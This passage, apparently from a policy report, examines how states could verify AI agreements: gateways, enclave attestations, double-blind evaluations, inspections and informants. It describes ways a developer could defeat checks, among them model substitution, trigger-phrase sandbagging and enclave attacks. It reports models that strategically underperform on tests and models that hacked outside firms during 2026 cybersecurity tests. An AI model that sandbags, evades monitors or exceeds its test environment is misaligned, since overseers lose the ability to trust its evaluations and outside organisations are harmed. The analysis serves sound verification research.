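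The complete gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second. Under the paper's worst-case assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 320 billion bits a second, more than 8,000 times as much. The real gap is smaller, since commercial network hardware is much faster than a Python program and a site could divide its traffic among many gateways. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. They also say security specialists would need to try to break it.

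Researchers have made more progress on exact reruns. Cankaya has reproduced the answers of Qwen3 4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, by imitating the order in which the original chips added numbers. The program is a proof of concept, and it is still unclear how much slower it may be than the original chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a much larger model's answers repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

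The three-cluster room is still only a design. The most similar machines come from nuclear disarmament, where researchers built devices that analyse measurements from a warhead and show inspectors only whether the warhead passes. A cluster that reruns AI models and interprets their answers is far more complicated than those devices, which do one narrow job. Cankaya concedes that after three decades of work, arms control researchers have not built complex electronics that both sides trust.

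Cankaya's alternative to the room is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an operator prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. In an experiment Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens once. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take the chip four weeks, and the largest models have many times more weights.

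Harack and colleagues list a realistic roadmap for the joint data centre among the remaining research tasks. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They also think developers could build and install some of the external verification devices within months. That timeline seems plausible for a simple tap but optimistic for the whole system, because nobody has tested the parts together against a capable opponent.

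### The fear of espionage

The obvious objection is that monitoring brings a rival's hardware and inspectors close to some of the world's most valuable files. Harack and colleagues admit that verification opens new routes for attackers, and that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. A joint site might be an especially tempting target because it would hold samples from many data centres.

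The gateway's design guards well against spying, because a spying device has to get its information out and the operator sees a copy of everything the gateway sends. Before the hashes reach the inspectors, the operator's own equipment converts them from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. Baker and colleagues add that both sides should agree on simple, open designs, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. An operator can probably satisfy itself that a device with one fixed task does only that task.

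The machines that rerun the work are harder to defend because they have to read model weights and customers' messages, and at least one of them belongs to the inspectors. Cankaya says that even a few bits leaking from these machines could matter, whereas an operator's main data centre can leak somewhat more without defeating the agreement. But the checking room may need only three server racks, so guards can protect it far more strictly than a whole data centre. Its output can also be very short, such as the hashes of any records that broke the rules.

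A checking room in every data centre lets sensitive data stay where it is, but each room gives spies another target. A single joint centre is easier to guard, but operators have to send it encrypted data and trust that nobody will break the encryption or break into the building. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that a later inspection reveals less. For military AI itself, they suggest research into monitored data centres in movable containers whose location would stay secret. Until somebody has tested such arrangements, governments will probably be much more willing to accept gateways on commercial sites than to let a rival's computers read their best models.

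### Chips outside the facility

Even perfect records would cover only the chips behind the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared chips out of their design. If a developer runs a forbidden test on 16 chips across town or in another country, the monitored facility's records will not show the test. Monitoring would cover the rented servers in the earlier example only if their host state had agreed to it there.

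A monitored facility can still make outside tests harder by controlling how models leave. A one-terabyte model file is hard to pass off as customer traffic, and the operator has to account for what it sends. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the facility encrypts a finished model with two keys, one from the inspectors and one from the side being inspected. The model then goes to the joint data centre for checks, and the inspectors release their key only if the model passes. Until then, the developer can't run the model anywhere else, so it can't use hidden chips to rehearse for the official test.

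Once the inspectors release the key, the developer has a working copy of the model and can take it anywhere. Baker and colleagues mention keeping weights permanently encrypted so that only chips with verification features could run them. That would extend control beyond the building, but it depends on the chip security they doubt, and it would not control models that are already free to download.

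## Proving that the tested model is the model in use

A developer can defeat an official test by submitting one model and using another, without needing a hidden cluster or a foreign data centre. Suppose an agreement forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of attacks on power grids, and a developer's best model scores 80 per cent. The developer could submit an older model that scores 40 per cent, get approval, and then sell the better model under the same name. It could also submit a copy of the better model that it had weakened for the test.

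Companies that sell access to AI models already have a commercial reason to do something similar. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a provider bills customers for one model and covertly runs another. The replacement might be a smaller model, or the same model with its weights rounded more coarsely to save computation. A developer cheating on an agreement would give the weaker model to inspectors rather than customers.

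### Three claims behind a score

Inspectors who rely on a score have to believe that the developer submitted the right model, that the testers ran the agreed test on it, and that the test measured what the model can really do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a slightly different list, which also requires keeping both sides' secrets safe. They call the technical methods for identifying the model and protecting the secrets "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations", though they doubt that existing chips are secure enough. They are much less optimistic about measuring what a model can do.

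### What happens when one weight changes

Inspectors can identify a model by its hash, a short fingerprint of the kind a monitored facility would keep of its network traffic. For example, a toy model with two weights, 1 and 2, might be stored in a file that reads "12". A standard hash function, SHA-256, turns this file into a string of 64 characters that begins 6b51d431. If the developer changes the second weight to 3, the file reads "13" and the string changes throughout, now beginning 3fdba35f.

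A model with a trillion weights also has a 64-character hash, and nobody can feasibly build a second model with the same one.

A hash alone doesn't prove which model was tested, because the developer could publish the hash of its strong model and report the score of its weak one. Inspectors also need evidence that the chips running the test had loaded the file with that hash.

### From the weights to a signed result

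A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, can provide evidence that the tested model is the model in use. It is a sealed area of a processor that can prove which program it ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The enclave also encrypts everything it holds in memory so that the computer's owner cannot read it.

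Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test models inside enclaves. With one check added from a later Google pilot, the procedure is as follows:

1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts up, and the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads. The chip signs these hashes together with a new public encryption key.
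3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. They also send the chip a random number to sign, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
4. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the evaluator does the same with the questions.
5. The enclave hashes the weights and the test, runs the test, and releases a single overall score.
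6. The chip signs an attestation that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. The attestation goes into a public log.
7. When the developer later offers the model to users, it loads the weights into another enclave, which hashes them and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the log.

The developer in the example would fail only at the last step, because the log would hold the hash of the model that scored 40 per cent and the enclave would not serve the better one. But this works only if the developer has to serve its models from enclaves. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could require this of all deployed models. The requirement would need to cover models used by the developer's own staff as well as by its customers, since a company can profit from a strong model without selling it.

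The hash also has to cover the software around the model as well as the weights, because the same model can do more if that software gives it a web browser or lets it reason for longer. If the attestation leaves the software out, the developer can submit the model for testing without these additions and then use it with them.

### Permitted updates

Developers frequently change their models. According to Scher and Thiergart, they often do so between giving a model to outside testers and releasing it. A hash can't show whether a change is a small correction or a complete replacement, and a strict rule would require a new test after every change.

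Schnabl and colleagues propose making the change inside an enclave instead. The enclave loads the original model, applies an agreed operation, hashes both versions, and signs a statement that the new version came from the original. Their prototype does this for quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. They expect the method to work for further training too. Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious audit trail that would show whether one model was derived from another with only a few changes.

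These records prove where a model came from, but not that its abilities are the same. A little further training could teach a model a lot about power grids while barely altering most of its weights. An agreement could therefore list a few operations that need no new test, such as quantisation by an approved program, and require a new test after any other change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. An unchanged hash would be an easy condition to check.

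### What the Cambridge prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, which they quantised to 4 bits each. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which tests general knowledge; a summarisation task; and ToxicChat, which tests whether a model produces toxic answers. The enclave ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. For comparison, they ran the quantised model without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, and a more precise 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI models use.

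| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave had little effect on the scores and slightly more than doubled the price. Most of the cost came from not using a GPU. The paper says the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the prices in its table give that ratio for the processor without an enclave, and about 48 with one. At 1.84 tokens a second, the billion-token test from earlier would take 17 years, even with this small model.

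GPUs with built-in enclaves have removed most of this slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's version slows an 8-billion-weight Llama model by less than 7 per cent and has almost no effect on a 70-billion-weight one. Model size was a more serious limit, because large models need several GPUs at once. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called the lack of support for this the technology's central limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, with about 180 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the one-terabyte model in the earlier example.

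### Hiding the questions from the developer

Developers have reason to hide their weights, and evaluators have reason to hide their questions, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to answer them. A model can also be trained on the questions by accident, if they end up in a large collection of training text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half. It cites another that found such leaks inflate scores, with a larger effect in larger models.

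Normally, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers or the developer hands over its weights, so one side has to risk exposing its secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an effective evaluation has to protect both sides, and that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first attempt to do this with a GPU enclave, a rehearsal in 2024 by the non-profit OpenMined and staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took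 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind with real secrets on both sides, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The tested model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran in an enclave on a single H100. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, ran one evaluation with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. These questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, hate speech and chemical weapons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another evaluation with its own questions about harmful content.

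The developer and the evaluator may also want to hide parts of their code, which makes it harder for each to check that the other's program won't copy its secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out sensitive passages, as long as the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. They could not apply this fully to Gemini, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew it could not inspect some of the code and accepted this.

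The pilot shows that two organisations can keep their secrets from each other during a test, at least when neither tries very hard to cheat. It provides less evidence about whether a developer could submit a different model from the one in use, because the technical report contains no scores and describes no comparison between the weights in the enclave and those Google serves to the public.

Hidden questions also make it harder to show that the evaluator ran the agreed test. The developer sees only the hash of the questions, so it has to trust whoever approved them. A rival state might add questions designed to reveal how the model was built. Releasing only one overall score would limit how much such questions could reveal. The two governments could also let a third state review the questions and confirm their hash.

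An enclave that releases only a score might make some forbidden tests acceptable, since nobody would obtain the attack or pathogen the model designed. This would require a program inside the enclave to grade the answers, whereas in the Google pilot AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them.

### Whether rivals could trust the chip

Enclaves protect a customer from a dishonest cloud provider as long as the provider doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's software, because building it required private signing keys. These compromises are reasonable between partners, but a suspicious government would probably reject them.

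The chips would be harder to trust under an agreement between the United States and China. The leading GPU enclaves are American products, so China would have to trust that Washington had not pressed the manufacturer for a backdoor. American inspectors would worry about tampering, since the chip they relied on might sit in a Chinese data centre where engineers could work on it undisturbed. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could forge an attestation for any model.

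Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. Some let an observer infer secrets from side effects of a computation, and others let an attacker interfere with the processor or its memory. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws, and because an attestation includes the software version, inspectors can reject chips without the fix. Physical attacks are harder to rule out. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. They expect secure replacements to take several years if the flaws cannot be fixed.

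Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to defeat every type of chip that the other party trusts. But the weights and questions would pass through every enclave, so breaking one would be enough to leak both. Inspectors could also run the test in a joint data centre, where neither side would be alone with the hardware.

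*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware for this situation. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that can read everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys and could also permanently disable the chip. All the designs would be public so that rival states could inspect them.

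The second processor could sign test results, as an enclave does, and could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run when the model scored too high on a test. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

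### Checking a model by its answers

If a developer won't serve its models from enclaves, inspectors can still compare the answers its service returns with those the tested model would give. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the tested model. Ordinary settings, such as how much randomness the developer allows, make all the answers more surprising or all of them less so. If the developer sends only some requests to another model, a minority of the answers are much more surprising than the rest.

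When another model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the method detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest services. The method is therefore reliable enough for choosing which services to investigate further, but not for accusing one, since checks on 100 honest services might produce up to seven false alarms.

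The inspectors also need a copy of the claimed model, or access to one in an enclave, to calculate how surprising an answer is. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual audit questions and send only those to the claimed model. Inspectors would have to disguise their questions as ordinary requests. These tests don't work on a model that the developer keeps for its own staff, because inspectors can't send it questions.

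### A genuine test of a model that underperforms

Suppose the developer submits the real model but has trained it to fail questions about power grids unless the user includes a secret phrase. The model scores 40 per cent in the enclave. The developer then sells the same weights, and users who know the phrase get the full 80 per cent performance. The hashes match at every step because the model never changed. The genuine attestation makes a misleading score look more trustworthy.

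A developer can design a model to sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its ability on tests. A model might also sandbag without anyone intending it to, if it has learned during training that high scores on dangerous subjects lead to restrictions. Schnabl and colleagues cite research by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can strategically underperform in evaluations.

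A model has to recognise a test to underperform only during tests. Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't prevent this, since the model still reads them. Five hundred questions in a row about power station control systems look very different from a normal customer's requests. Evaluators could mix test questions with realistic work, or repeat the test later through the public service and compare the scores. Neither method would reveal an ability that the model shows only when given a secret phrase.

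Evaluators might do better by training the model themselves. If a few correct examples raise its score from 40 to 80 per cent, it probably had the ability already. Scher and Thiergart agree that effective evaluations may require further training or access to the model's internal workings. But the developer would have to approve much more complicated code, and the enclave would have to destroy a copy that the training had made better at attacking power grids. A low score after training would also be ambiguous, because the evaluators might have used the wrong examples.

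Another approach is to look for sandbagging in the model's training history. Petrie and colleagues think their hardware could plausibly verify that a developer never trained a model to underperform, but that this would be very difficult to do without exposing the developer's secrets. They call the wider task of making tests robust to such training "a very difficult open problem". Scher and Thiergart say that proving a test has drawn out a model's full ability may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. They support this prediction about future models with argument, not experiments. It still seems wise to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one, since a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one on questions it has never seen.

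### Copies and models that inspectors never see

An attestation describes one test of one set of weights. It can't show that nobody tested another copy on undeclared chips, because such a test leaves no trace in the public log. The copy has the same hash as the original, but inspectors would have to find it before they could compare the two.

An attestation also cannot show that the developer has no better model. The company in the example could submit the model that scores 40 per cent, serve only that model to the public, and keep the better one for its own research, and every check in the enclave would still succeed.

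Inspectors could reduce this gap by starting from the training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning parts of a declared run and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the model in use. If a monitored facility recorded a hash at the end of every large run, inspectors could ask for a test result for each resulting model. A developer that trained three models and submitted two would have to explain the third. This would miss models that the developer trained on unmonitored chips or before the agreement began.

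For other models, Scher and Thiergart would rely on national intelligence. They expect a state with a much stronger model to use it widely, because the economic and military benefits would be large, and they think rivals might notice the effects. But they say two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. A government that broke the agreement would probably want a secret model for those purposes.

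Company audits have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They recommend the lowest as a starting point for frontier developers, but auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

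## Declarations, inspections and informants

Inspectors rely less on a developer's own declaration when other companies must report the same test. If a developer hires an outside evaluator and rents chips, the evaluator and the chip supplier also have records of the work, and an agreement could require all three companies to report it.

### Three reports on one test

The developer would list each declarable evaluation that it ran or commissioned, with the subject, dates, place and the model's hash. The evaluator would list its clients and the tests it carried out. The computing provider would keep its rental records and give inspectors the developer's on request. Nobody would have to reveal the questions or the scores, because inspectors only need to establish that a test took place.

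Suppose a developer commissions three tests in March, rents the chips for all three from the same provider, and leaves one of them, a power-grid test, out of its declaration.

| Test | Developer declares | Evaluator declares | Provider's record for those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 300 chip-hours | the test | 300 chip-hours |
| Persuasion | 600 chip-hours | the test | 600 chip-hours |
| Power grid | nothing | the test | 768 chip-hours |

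Suppose a developer leaves a test out of its declaration. It accounts for 900 chip-hours, but its compute provider billed it for 1,668. The missing 768 chip-hours are equivalent to 16 chips running for two days. The evaluator declared the test, so inspectors find the omission when they compare the two declarations. If the evaluator had also omitted it, inspectors could still ask about the 768 chip-hours, although the developer might claim that the chips had done ordinary work.

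Many mismatches would be innocent. A job might crash and need a second run, or a developer might rent chips for a week and use them for two days. If 1,000 honest firms report each month and 5 per cent make a mistake, inspectors have 50 mismatches to resolve every month.

If all three firms collude, their reports agree and inspectors find nothing by comparing them. The matching reports may even make inspectors more confident than they should be. Competition authorities face the same problem with price-fixing cartels, and many let the first member to confess escape the fine. An AI agreement could copy this rule, so that each firm would worry about another confessing first. An evaluator with twenty honest clients would have a lot to lose by protecting one dishonest one.

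But many secret tests involve only one firm. A developer that tests its own model with its own staff and chips files the only report, so there is nothing to compare it with. Leniency would also not help with a foreign subsidiary under the same management, and a government that ordered a test could tell every firm involved what to write. Cross-checks are therefore best at catching a company that hides a commissioned test from its own government, although an evaluator in a non-party state would not have to file a report.

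As a partial substitute within a single company, Scher suggests having five or more employees from different divisions each sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way or planned. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks the employees' statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would at least make it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody knew.

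### How long tests stay unseen without a duty to report

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long a third-party test can stay out of public view. In each, the public learned of a cybersecurity test only because the model being tested reached outside systems. Irregular, a testing company, was involved in the tests of Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models.

| Developer | Tester | Date of the test | Date the public learned | Delay |
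|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | April (earliest case) | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Google | Irregular | May | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Meta | Irregular | unknown | 5 August | unknown |

Anthropic announced its cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest to April. Irregular told Google about the May tests in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, and Google confirmed them in September after questions from The Wall Street Journal. CNA's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* covers Meta's announcement. The delay between Meta's test and its announcement can't be calculated without a date for the test.

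The shortest delay in the table, 13 weeks, is about 125 times as long as the 17.5 hours that the billion-token test would take on 16 H100s. These cases probably understate how long an ordinary test stays unseen, because nobody has a reason to publicise a test in which nothing goes wrong. None of the companies was hiding a test from treaty inspectors, so the delays reflect ordinary confidentiality and slow discovery. A developer trying to conceal a test would presumably keep it secret for longer.

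The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, was much quicker. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute began a test on 25 July, noticed a problem on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI published its account the next day, ten days after the test began. But Anthropic had made its own announcement only days earlier, so the institute may have been under unusual pressure to be open.

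The dates also affect whether negotiators should require reports of known problems or declarations before each test. If Google had been required to report problems only once it knew of them, it would have had nothing to report until July. A duty to declare each test beforehand would have put the May tests on record in May, whether or not anyone noticed a problem. The declaration would need to give the location of the weights, chips and testers as well as the evaluator's address, because a company can run tests away from its headquarters. Irregular, for example, is based in Tel Aviv, as Griffin and Metz note in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, but its tests could take place elsewhere.

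### Routine inspections and the lesson of Iraq

In a routine inspection, inspectors visit declared sites and compare what they find with the declarations. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked mainly in this way, checking that the nuclear material at declared facilities matched the state's accounts. Iraq passed these checks at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, while it worked on uranium enrichment in buildings the inspectors did not visit. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access to Iraq, and within months they uncovered the programme.

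The IAEA responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997, which each state can choose to accept. States that accept it declare much more, including research and equipment manufacture that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium.

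An AI agreement could copy the wider declarations fairly easily. Besides their chips, developers would report evaluation contracts, exports of model weights and the staff who work on dangerous subjects. Scher adds that the IAEA systematically reads published science for signs of undeclared work, and that inspectors could do the same with AI research. They might find a paper containing a result that no declared test could have produced.

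Surface sampling is harder to copy for AI. Uranium particles can stay in a building for years after the work has stopped, whereas an AI test leaves mostly digital records, which the owner of the computers can delete. Inspectors who gave two hours' notice could catch a 17.5-hour test in progress, but only if they happened to arrive on the right day. Otherwise they would need records that the owner couldn't alter, such as those of a monitored facility.

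Resident inspectors avoid the problem of timing because they work at the site every day. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI developer, a resident inspector could attend meetings, read budgets and notice when six engineers were away for two weeks. Scher also considers a milder version, in which the company keeps an auditable record of its meetings, code changes and computer use, and supplies parts of it on request. He expects companies to accept this more readily, but says it gives weaker evidence of compliance. Both designs cover only organisations the inspectors already know about.

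### The inspection that no state has requested

Besides routine visits, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop a request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The convention has been in force since 1997, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right.

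The United States has formally accused Russia of breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention but has never requested a challenge inspection there. States have generally preferred to use other parts of the convention, which let them ask each other for clarification or ask its secretariat for technical help. In Syria, special fact-finding missions investigated alleged chemical attacks.

Governments probably hold back from requesting inspections because of the risks. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases or chemical companies. The accuser also has to name a site, which may reveal how its spies learned of it. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the material is gone, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. A government that is fairly sure of its evidence may therefore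 prefer to publish it or impose sanctions.

The procedure is also slow compared with an AI test. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site. In those five days, 16 H100s could run the billion-token test six times and still leave time to erase the disks. The state may also cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers to protect its secrets. A chemical inspector can still take samples from a tank, but an AI inspector would learn little from logged-off computers beyond the number of chips.

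Nobody has used the right to request a challenge inspection, perhaps partly because it deters cheating, but that doesn't explain why governments that already suspect a breach still don't ask for one. Negotiators of an AI agreement should probably assume that members will rarely challenge each other, and make sure that the agreement works without challenges.

An AI agreement could make short-notice visits routine. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, so asking for one didn't amount to an accusation. An AI agreement could set a similar quota, or let the inspectorate choose some sites at random. Scher suggests an alternative: inspectors would apply for a search warrant from an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. The judge could look at secret evidence without publishing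 it.

A right to demand challenge inspections would still be worth having for the rare cases when a government has strong evidence of a violation, since refusing one would be a breach. But acting on that evidence can lead the accused government to leave the agreement. When the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two undeclared sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

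### The arithmetic of random checks

Random visits work much better against a long programme of tests than against a single one. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of catching each test, and the chances are independent, the formula for sampling a monitored facility's records gives their chance of catching at least one test:

| Secret tests | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
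| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

A developer that rehearsed for an official test every week would therefore run a serious risk of being caught within a few months, but a state that tested only once whether a model can design a pathogen would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection. Random checks are thus less likely to catch the forbidden pathogen test, which is the more dangerous of the two.

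Assuming independence also overstates the inspectors' chance of catching a developer. A developer that has found a building inspectors never visit can use it for all 20 tests. In the extreme case, inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of knowing about the building, and so a 5 per cent chance of catching the developer, however many tests it runs. Changing how inspectors select sites from time to time, or adding a different source of information, would bring the chances of detecting each test closer to independent.

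Even a 5 per cent chance of detecting a secret test can require many inspections. Suppose the parties have declared 2,000 sites and a secret test at one of them lasts a day. If inspectors have to be present during the test, they need to visit 100 sites every day, or make 36,500 visits a year. If each site keeps tamper-proof records for a year and inspectors can recognise the test in them, 100 visits a year give the same chance. Reliable records would therefore help inspectors far more than a larger staff would. Neither kind of inspection can find a test at an undeclared site.

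### Rewards, asylum and interviews

People who know about a test can report it wherever it takes place. Scher, who catalogued 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence work would probably be the most effective methods for finding covert projects. Both already exist, so states could use them without waiting for new hardware.

Scher recommends secure, anonymous channels for informants, with strong rewards. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This could work well against companies. If a government ran the test, there might be no fine to share, so the members of the agreement would need their own fund to pay rewards.

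Informants also need protection, since a reward is of little use in prison. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families, which would matter most for people whose own government ordered the test. But an informant who moves to a rival state looks like a defector, and the accused government will call the report a fabrication. Sometimes that is true, as when an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The United States used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he later admitted that he had made it up. Inspectors should therefore treat a report as a reason to look for chips, payments or copies of weights, and pay the reward only if they find such evidence.

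A secret test is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each person who knows independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 98 per cent when 200 people know and about 10 per cent when five know. The 2 per cent is invented, but any small figure gives a similar contrast. Training a large model in secret would take a large team, while a handful of trusted engineers could run the billion-token test.

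Interviews can help when nobody comes forward. Inspectors could ask several employees separately what they worked on in a given month and compare the answers with the declarations. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff, though with representatives of the inspected state present. Scher likewise suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher from a hostile inspector, but an employee hiding a government project is unlikely to admit it in front of an official from that government.

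The catalogue also includes sting operations and lie detectors, though Scher admits that the reliability of lie detectors is unproven. Stings could be particularly useful against colluding firms. Inspectors would pose as customers who wanted an undeclared test or unrecorded chips, and see which firms accepted. After a few prosecutions, evaluators and providers would have to wonder whether the next customer was an inspector. Stings would need the consent of the state where they took place, so they are much less practical in a state outside the agreement.

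All of these methods could be abused. Scher warns that governments might use the wider set of measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A duty to inform on colleagues, for example, would be much more dangerous in a country without independent courts. Scher considers whistleblower channels among the least risky options because they don't require general surveillance.

### How much an auditor can vouch for

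Auditors combine several of these methods inside one company, reading records, questioning staff and comparing what they find with the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such audits. Only the highest would rule out significant deception, and it is not yet feasible, so no audit available today could certify that a developer had run no secret tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose the second level, AAL-2, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at this level would see more confidential material than under current best practice, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole company as well as individual models.

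AAL-2 could make some tests harder to hide. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to staff interviews, governance records and records of how a company allocates its computing. An auditor who saw that a team had used 768 chip-hours for no stated purpose could ask staff about it. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, which would probably include any model it didn't want to submit.

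Auditors have to be both well informed and independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public body to oversee the auditors. These measures would make it harder for a developer to choose an auditor it expected to collude. Under an international agreement, a rival government might also insist on choosing some of the auditors.

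### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Two months later, both companies had signed agreements, but on very different terms.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Its six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can remove information in a few predefined categories.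 METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind.

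Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff were to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access it calls "not comparable" to an employee's. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would at least show outsiders what it could not examine.

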